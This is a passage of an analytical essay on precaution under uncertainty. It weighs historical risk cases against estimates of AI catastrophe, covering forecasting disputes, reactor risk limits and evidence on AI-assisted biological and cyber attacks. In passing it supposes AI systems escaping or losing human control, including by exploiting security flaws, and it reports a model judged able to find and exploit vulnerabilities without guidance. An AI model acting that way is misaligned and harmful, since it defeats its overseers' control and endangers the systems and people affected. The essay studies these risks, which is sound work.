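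About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the suspected danger. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The scientists ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976.

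No one had fallen ill from recombinant DNA, and no one could say how likely such an illness was. But scientists could study the proposed mechanism one step at a time. They found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonized the gut very poorly. In one set of experiments, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and gave them to mice, and the virus was far less infectious in that form than on its own. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

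A skeptic can fairly count Asilomar as a false alarm. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the harmless outcome doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, any more than a house that never burns down shows that insuring it was a mistake. Asilomar is more useful as an example of rules that got looser as the evidence came in. The people who made the rules had a strong interest in loosening them, because they were holding up their own work.

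### The collider that might have swallowed the Earth

Critics asked physicists whether a particle collider, which smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light, could destroy the planet. The only complete protection was not to run the machine. At the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, the main fear was a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that might convert everything it touched into more of the same. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main fear was a black hole.

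The laboratories reviewed the danger and concluded it was negligible. They argued mainly that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years without destroying anything. One calculation put the chance of a disaster at less than 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected to taking such numbers at face value. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, and the argument may be wrong. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

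P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of the risk then comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

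Such mistakes are common enough to matter. The RHIC calculation had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that even a one in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The calculation did contain a flaw, which Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so fixing the flaw didn't reveal a greater danger.

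Engineering has a clearer example of a low estimate that was wrong. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman after the *Challenger* explosion put the chance at about one in 100 launches. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster.

The LHC's defenders had a better argument than a single long calculation. They gave several reasons in layers, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

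- Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- A black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and the Earth would have stopped them, so they must be harmless.
- A neutral, stable black hole able to eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

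Ord and colleagues thought this approach much stronger but still insufficient. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths in exchange for running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, and one chance in 10,000 that the whole safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming a figure that low. A physicist might answer that the assumption is modest, because even if the argument were flawed, a disaster would still require that stable, dangerous black holes be possible and that the LHC be able to make one.

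Physicists gave much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 work on how courts should handle such cases, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The work objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far greater than the probability it gives. The same objection applies to General Electric's estimate of how often reactors would fail to shut down.

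Ord and colleagues argue that the objection doesn't rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Here again, a mechanism makes a remote danger worth considering. Their argument also doesn't support a precise high estimate of risk, because it shows that a tiny probability is unreliable but not what should replace it.

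CERN, the laboratory that built the LHC, switched it on in September 2008. Society accepted a review by experts, which cost very little. It rejected the expensive precaution, giving up the experiment, mainly because the case for any mechanism of catastrophe was weak.

### Very large volcanic eruptions

Volcanoes, by contrast, may show that a danger with a good frequency estimate and a known mechanism can still attract little spending. The last eruption of magnitude 7, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed tens of thousands of people nearby. It also cooled much of the Northern Hemisphere, ruining harvests in Europe and North America the following year.

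Large eruptions leave traces of sulfur in polar ice, so scientists can count them over thousands of years. The volcanologist Lara Mani, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says these records suggest a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next century. That is about 1 in 550 a year, more than 1,000 times the yearly chance of an impact by a 1 km asteroid. The asteroid would probably do far more damage, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in expected loss. Estimates for even larger eruptions are less certain, and Beard and colleagues note that volcanologists often consider one widely cited figure too pessimistic.

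Cassidy and Mani, in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, say there is no coordinated action or large-scale investment to prepare the world for huge eruptions. Suppose an eruption would cost $1 trillion and better preparation could prevent 1% of the loss. With a 1 in 550 chance of an eruption each year, that preparation would be worth about $18 million a year. NASA has been requesting nearly $300 million a year to defend against asteroids.

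In January 2022 an undersea volcano in Tonga sent ash 58 km into the air and raised tsunamis nearly 20 meters high. The eruption killed four people and lasted only 11 hours, and Eos' *People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes* reports that scientists consider it a near miss. It does not seem to have increased volcano budgets the way the comet impact on Jupiter boosted support for asteroid surveys.

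Spending on preparation for huge eruptions is probably low partly because nobody knows how to stop one. In *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022), a commentary in *Nature*, Cassidy and Mani argue that deflecting an asteroid once seemed equally inconceivable. They want research on whether engineers could make an eruption less explosive by altering the magma or the rock around it. But much of the useful preparation, such as monitoring, warnings and public education, can reduce deaths without any control over the volcano. The lack of a way to prevent eruptions is therefore a weak justification for the low spending, even if it helps explain it.

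### Three principles of precaution

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments endorsed a general principle that contradicts the strong skeptic's rule. They agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle does not specify how much evidence is needed to justify a measure or how much the measure may cost. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have tried to be more specific.

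The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why it fails as a general rule. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, depending on how things turn out. Maximin picks the first because 6 is better than 5, even if there is only a 1% chance of the worse outcome. In 2006 Gardiner therefore proposed using it only under four conditions:

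- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or only very insecurely.
- People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The lunar quarantine fits Gardiner's conditions fairly well if the only choice is between isolating the astronauts and letting them go home. Nobody could estimate the probability of a lunar plague, three weeks of freedom mattered little, and a plague would have been unacceptable. But if staying on Earth is also an option, maximin favors that, because the quarantine might leak. Gardiner can avoid this conclusion because his second condition, that the forgone gains matter little, fails when the United States cared a lot about reaching the Moon.

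The main difficulty is the requirement that the threat be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on this requirement. But to decide that a lunar microbe is a realistic threat and a world-ending pencil is not, we need at least a rough judgment of probability, and under the first condition such judgments are unreliable or unavailable. Gardiner's principle therefore shifts the dispute with the skeptic to which threats count as realistic. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly that no single rule captures the idea of precaution. It argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better, and that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong.

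In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He argues for special precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible, on three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Third, a danger with unknown odds differs from one with known odds.

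Volcanoes suit this principle because their frequency is fairly well known and governments still do little. Governments would have to pay for preparations this year, but the benefits may not come for centuries. In this case, though, Sunstein's first two grounds add nothing to the break-even formula, because they only require officials to calculate the expected loss correctly and act on it. The third ground could add something, but it does not specify how much extra to spend when the odds are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues instead that people may reasonably give more weight to worse outcomes even when they know the exact probabilities, which would justify spending above the break-even point on volcanoes too.

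Considering worst cases can also count against a precaution, because the precaution itself might cause one. Someone might fear that drilling into magma to weaken an eruption would instead trigger it, although Cassidy and Mani say geothermal projects have drilled into magma with little damage. The 1976 swine flu vaccination program is a less speculative example, because it did cause harm.

The third approach concerns losses that can't be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when better information about its value would arrive later. Development is permanent, but a decision to wait can be reversed. They showed that waiting has an extra value, now called option value, because it lets people use the later information.

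Asilomar makes a good illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an experiment is worth 10 if it is harmless and costs 100 if it releases a dangerous organism, and the chance of danger is 5%. Going ahead gives an expected value of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Now suppose that a year of safer research would reveal whether the experiment is dangerous, and that the delay would lower its benefit from 10 to 9. The scientists would go ahead only if it were harmless, so waiting gives

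0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

Waiting a year is better, even though going ahead at once has a positive expected value. But if the scientists learned nothing during that year, they would only lose the benefit of acting sooner. It mattered that the Asilomar rules let most research continue under containment, because scientists kept learning, and what they learned allowed the rules to be loosened.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends buying this kind of option when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he acknowledged that "irreversible" is hard to define, since any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction. Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient who dies waiting for a postponed drug doesn't benefit when researchers later find that it was safe to make.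 Option value therefore favors precaution only when the harm from acting would be harder to undo than the harm from waiting, and when people will learn something by waiting.

### Tests to apply to AI

The wider sample suggests that people will accept a precaution without a frequency estimate, but will do less when the evidence for the mechanism is weak. NASA isolated a few astronauts in case they carried a germ that probably didn't exist, and CERN reviewed its collider's safety but still switched it on. Nuclear engineers, who could explain step by step how a broken pipe would lead to melted fuel, demanded far more extensive precautions. Seven hand-picked cases can't prove a general rule, and the volcanoes show that strong evidence doesn't guarantee spending. Still, it seems reasonable to do more when the mechanism is better supported, because someone who can't estimate *p* has more reason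 to act on a danger whose steps others can check than on one that is merely conceivable.

The features that survive as tests for AI are these:

- Evidence for a mechanism, beyond the bare possibility of a catastrophe.
- An estimate of its probability, which is not essential but can justify a larger cost.
- Some reason to think the safeguard would work, and a way to find out more.
- A lead time long enough that waiting for a clear warning would be too late.
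- A cost that people can measure against the protection it buys, and rules they can relax if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared.

None of the three original precedents passed every test at the start. The asteroid search came closest, lacking only a trial of deflection.

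## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated in the same way?

People can justify a precaution without knowing how likely the catastrophe is, but they need some idea of the probability to decide how much to spend. The many estimates for AI run from practically zero to near certainty, and there is no catalog of past events to check them against.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who doubt that anyone can calibrate such numbers, made their full case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to basing policy on the probability of a unique event, though not in principle to assigning one. They argue that a government should explain its restrictions to the people they affect, and that a number with no method behind it isn't an explanation. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write,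 readers would ask to see the evidence.

### Frequencies, models and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. The insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses. They find no past events similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

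A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out everything except which plaster bust contains a stolen jewel. Forecasters have tried to model the arrival of AGI by estimating how many computations a human brain performs and assuming that an AI would need about as many. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far more tenuous than the ones used to estimate asteroid risk. The assumptions also have no bearing on whether people would lose control of an AI. A skeptic is left with only the forecaster's track record, and would have to trust the estimate because the same person's earlier judgments were good.

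Narayanan and Kapoor accept asteroids as an exception because astronomers can combine counting with a model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Physics, with some data from nuclear weapons tests, shows how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because an impact is purely physical, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI.

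Their contrast is slightly too sharp, because a nuclear plant isn't a purely physical system either. Its operators make mistakes, but Rasmussen's team included human error in its probabilistic risk assessment, and its estimate was within a factor of about five of the later worldwide record. However, the team had a finished design to analyze and failure rates for many of its parts, and nobody has either for a superintelligent AI.

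### An attempt at reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to find reference classes anyway, while describing the exercise as rough and full of judgment calls. The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one picks and how one combines them.

Most of that spread comes from the choice of comparison. One comparison is with species that met a newly arrived and far more intelligent one, as large animals did when humans reached their continents. Between zero and 67% of those species died out, depending on which animals one counts. Another comparison is with other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and exploding stars, and gives an estimate of at most 0.056%. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with its favorite comparison. Freitas-Groff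 replies that the exercise at least shows that pessimists have to rely mainly on the effect of humans on other animals.

Even a single class leaves a lot of room. Suppose that *n* inventions have looked threatening and none has caused human extinction. With one common starting assumption, which statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimated chance for the next such invention is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

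If someone lists 80 threatening inventions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is about 0.6%. Grouping the same inventions into 7 broad categories raises it to about 6%. These are close to the lowest and highest results Freitas-Groff gets for this class. Starting instead from the assumption that every rate is equally likely would roughly double both. The only historical evidence behind these estimates is that people have survived so far, and the analyst chooses how to count the inventions and which starting assumption to use.

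### The forecasting tournament and later forecasts

The most thorough attempt at the third method began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers. Others were "superforecasters", generalists known for accurate predictions, usually about politics and world affairs.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures that look like zero on the published graph. The participants had four months to persuade one another and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)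 reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons people gave and found no quantitative models of how things would go wrong, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. AI Impacts defends its own surveys of AI researchers by noting that four differently worded questions got similar answers in 2023, which is evidence that respondents were consistent but not that they were right.

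Newer forecasts have not narrowed the range much. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the same institute asked a panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, a lower bar than extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the experts' median estimate of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

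These forecasts are awkward to put into the break-even formula, because *p* should be the probability without the precaution, and a forecast may already assume that people will take precautions. A low estimate of that kind can't show that the precautions are unnecessary. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of asteroids. If everyone were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, forecasts of the danger would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection program because of them. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

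### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers enormously and still have an excellent record, so records may not show whom to trust when forecasters disagree by a factor of 100. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

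F is better, but only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below G's floor. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When G forecasts 1% and the true probability is *p*, G's average score is worse by (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about 0.00000033. Luck makes a single score vary by roughly 0.3, and averaging *N* scores reduces this to 0.3/√*N*, so *N* has to be around a trillion before the luck is as small as the advantage. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, still requires about a hundred million forecasts.

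The arithmetic is right, but the setup makes the problem look worse than it has to be. F and G answer different questions, so their luck doesn't cancel out. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the 1% of questions with true probabilities below G's 1% floor, and about 100,000 questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. About 1,000 of those would fall below the floor. G's forecasts would imply that ten of these 1,000 events should happen, but only about five would. A test made up entirely of rare events would need fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts are right, there is a 95% chance that at least one event will happen. If each event really had a one-in-a-million chance, probably none would.

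Overestimates of rare events can therefore sometimes be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But ordinary forecasting records contain few questions about rare events, and there aren't 300 unrelated ways for humanity to go extinct that could be used to test forecasters. Skill at judging the chance of rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

The tournament offers a small test of this. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have been answered, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then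 at 2.3%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts. It doesn't make the experts' 3% estimate more credible, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no significant correlation with how much long-term danger they expected.

### Replies to the argument

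People who defend the forecasts point out that everyone makes them, with or without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible" and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Those are also judgments of probability, and "negligible" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. In another comment below their essay, a reader asks how they can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

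Numerical estimates also let people track how opinion changes. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion. During those weeks, newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. This is a good argument for making forecasts, but a weaker one for basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, because the Ukraine forecasters could watch an army gather at the border and soon found out whether they were right.

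Another dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Price argues that the burden should be heavier on one side when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms treat many false alarms as heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Since wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, he puts a very heavy burden on anyone who wants to dismiss it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the other side, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify it. They use this to excuse themselves from discussing why the estimates might be too low.

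Price focuses on the loss from doing too little (*L*), and Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the cost of doing something unnecessary (*C*). The break-even formula includes both. A huge *L* lowers the probability needed to justify a precaution, as Price says, but so does a small *C*. His argument is therefore most persuasive for cheap precautions and Narayanan and Kapoor's for expensive ones, but neither argument gives a value for *p*.

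Emergency cooling and smallpox vaccine were both adopted without a usable frequency for the catastrophes they guard against. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates is entirely right, it doesn't show that AI precautions must wait for a usable frequency. But in both precedents, a good understanding of how the catastrophe could happen partly made up for the missing frequency. The precedents therefore support AI precautions only if there is comparable evidence of how an AI catastrophe would happen.

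### Why evidence settles some disagreements and not others

An argument from 2026 explains the difference between asteroids and AI through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In its simplest form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. If both sides expected the evidence equally, the ratio is 1, and no amount of such evidence changes either side's mind.

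Suppose two astronomers, Alice and Bob, disagree about how often rocks 4 meters wide hit the Earth. Alice is 90% sure that it happens about once a year, and Bob is 10% sure. The only alternative they consider is once every ten years. Over the next five years they record five impacts, which is about 1,100 times as likely if the rate is once a year as if it is once every ten years. Alice's odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 10,000 to 1, and Bob's rise from 1 to 9 to about 123 to 1. Alice is now 99.99% sure and Bob is 99.2% sure, so their initial disagreement hardly matters.

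Now suppose they disagree by the same amount about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, with Alice at 90% and Bob at 10%, and ten years pass without one. Alice expected the danger to come mostly later, so even if a catastrophe is coming, she thinks each of those years had a 98% chance of passing without one. If no catastrophe is coming, that chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio for the decade is therefore 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which lowers Alice's estimate to 88% and Bob's to about 8%. They are still about 80 percentage points apart.

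Some evidence could even push them further apart. Say a new AI model finds thousands of unknown security flaws in common software. Alice thinks this is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, because an AI could use the flaws to escape control. Bob thinks it is half as likely, because companies will use the model to fix the flaws. Starting again from 90% and 10%, Alice rises to about 95% and Bob drops to about 5%.

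Critics of this argument answer that there is plenty of relevant evidence. Alien astronomers who had never seen an impact could still predict one if they understood gravity and saw a large rock approaching, and people can learn a lot about AI by studying algorithms, companies and governments. But the aliens would all be using the same physics, while the disagreement about AI is partly about which theory to use. Still, the argument assumes without proof that today's evidence fits the optimistic and pessimistic theories about equally well. My made-up ratio of 0.98 would be wrong if Alice's theory made firm predictions about the next few years.

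Both sides could make progress by agreeing in advance on a precursor and what it would mean, which requires each side to name a result that would count against its view. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a certain failure of control has an 80% chance of happening by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance otherwise. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 80, and Bob's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises from 10% to about 90%. If it doesn't, Alice's estimate falls from 90% to about 65%.

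### Comparing guesses with the limits for reactors

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI companies, Stuart Russell asks for proof that the companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He says they instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can't justify those numbers.

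Reports of his comparison differ. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes him as saying that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, starting from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a meltdown limit of one in a million and a gap of ten million times. The gaps probably differ because they use different time periods. A flat 10% is ten million times one in a hundred million. Spread over a century, 10% is only about one in a thousand a year, which is 100,000 times that figure.

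Real reactor limits are also looser than Russell's. British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Because these limits apply to each plant, 400 reactors that each had a one-in-a-million annual chance of a meltdown would together have one about every 2,500 years. Russell's figure makes more sense as a comparison with natural risks. In pretrial testimony on December 2, 2025, quoted by PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids. His figure roughly matches that risk, since an impact able to kill nearly everyone happens about once in 100 million years.

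The bigger problem is that Russell compares a guess with an engineering target. He said in the same testimony that he didn't know where the widely quoted estimates come from, and described one of them, 25% from the economist Daron Acemoglu, as a best guess. A regulator can check a reactor's fault tree branch by branch, but nobody can check a chief executive's guess that way, so the 100,000-fold gap doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

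But the comparison doesn't need the guesses to be accurate. Russell wants developers to demonstrate safety before they proceed, and someone who thinks the risk is 10% can't do that. Even if 10% over a century is 1,000 times too high, the yearly risk is still 100 times his limit. A developer who thinks the true risk is lower than that would have to show why, which is what Russell is asking for. A skeptic can reasonably answer that Russell chose the limit himself, and that no developer of a new technology could prove in advance that it meets the limit, just as the early reactor industry couldn't have.

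Some researchers want to make AI risk estimates more like those used in engineering. At present, companies mostly set limits on a model's capabilities as a substitute for limits on the likelihood of harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) complains that developers borrow the language of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes calculating expected harm for misuse, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Analysts would break each danger into scenarios, estimate the harm expected without AI, and use test scores to estimate how much AI adds. This resembles probabilistic risk assessment, and some of its inputs, such as the frequency of ordinary cyberattacks, can be measured, but others will remain judgments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests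 using subjective probabilities where experts can't agree on a likelihood, which at least shows readers which figures are guesses.

### When the estimates disagree about what to do

A wide range of estimates matters only if it changes the decision. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000. Take the loss as 8 billion lives at $1.6 million each, the value NASA's team used in 2003, and ignore future generations. A precaution that removes 1% of the risk then has these break-even probabilities:

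| Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Worth it at 1 in 20,000? | Worth it at 1 in 2,600? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 128,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 1 in 12,800 | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 128 | No | No |

The $1 billion precaution is worth its cost at either group's median estimate, and only someone who puts the risk very close to zero would reject it. Policymakers need reason to believe that the precaution would remove 1% of the risk, but they don't have to decide which group is right.

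The $1 trillion precaution isn't justified at either median, or even at 12%, which only a quarter of the AI experts exceeded. Hubinger's estimate of more than 1 in 95 a year would justify it, and so would a much larger *L*, such as one that counts everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that step to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A large enough loss would justify any precaution at any probability above zero, so the estimates would no longer affect the decision.

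The disagreement does matter for the $10 billion precaution, which falls between the medians. One response is to average the estimates. The experts' figure is so much higher that giving it a weight of just 9% is enough to justify the spending. But the same method lets anyone sway the result by naming an enormous number. If a forecaster claimed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone each year, a weight of only 0.1% on that claim would justify the $10 billion by itself. To give that forecaster less weight, policymakers have to judge the reasons behind the estimates as well as the estimates themselves.

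## Is there evidence of how an AI catastrophe would happen?

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence includes theory and scientific reasoning as well as harms already observed. For example, people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

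### What made the nuclear prediction reliable

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb predicted that it would be highly destructive before they tested it in July 1945. By then they had measured the main steps separately. Experiments in 1939 had shown that when a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. In December 1942 a reactor in Chicago kept such a chain reaction going. From the energy of a single split atom, physicists could calculate that splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium would release as much energy as nearly 20,000 tons of TNT. People already knew from ordinary explosives what a blast does to buildings and bodies.

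The prediction was imprecise. Before the test, the scientists bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual size was a little over 20,000 tons. The scientists also could not calculate from the physics how likely anyone was to use the bomb on a city.

Researchers can test many of the abilities that an AI catastrophe would require, much as the Chicago physicists tested the chain reaction, but they have no theory for calculating what a model will do from how a company trained it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of current AI methods, points out that engineers design how a system learns and not how it behaves, so what it learns is complex and hard to inspect (*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*). Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. Their nuclear example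 is a good answer to the strong rule, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Whether it is depends on the evidence for each step, which differs between misuse and loss of control.

### Misuse for a biological attack

For an AI-assisted biological attack to cause a catastrophe, someone has to want to carry it out, and an AI model has to give that person help that other sources would not, despite its safeguards. The attacker then has to do the laboratory work and release the germ, and the disease has to spread faster than health officials can contain it.

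There are precedents for the beginning and end of this sequence. Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda both tried to make biological weapons, and smallpox and influenza have shown how far a disease can spread. The dispute is about the middle, especially the marginal risk that AI adds. Bommasani and colleagues, like Casado, want policymakers to focus on that marginal risk.

Tests of the models' knowledge suggest that AI might add a lot to people's ability to create biological threats. Bommasani and colleagues report that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one such test. That month OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

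Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, though. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

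Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a sizable effect. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of success or cutting it by more than three-quarters. The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of newer ones. The trial can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. Still, it is the most direct evidence on this step, and it gives the skeptics some support, since more than nine in ten novices failed even with AI's help.

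### Misuse for a cyberattack

The evidence that AI could help carry out an attack is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. A cyberattack requires no laboratory, so an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and work through many steps) can do much of the job itself.

Companies have measured this ability for several years against thresholds they set in advance. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached Critical, the top level on its scale. After more tests, it had concluded by September 1 that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find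 unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with stronger safeguards.

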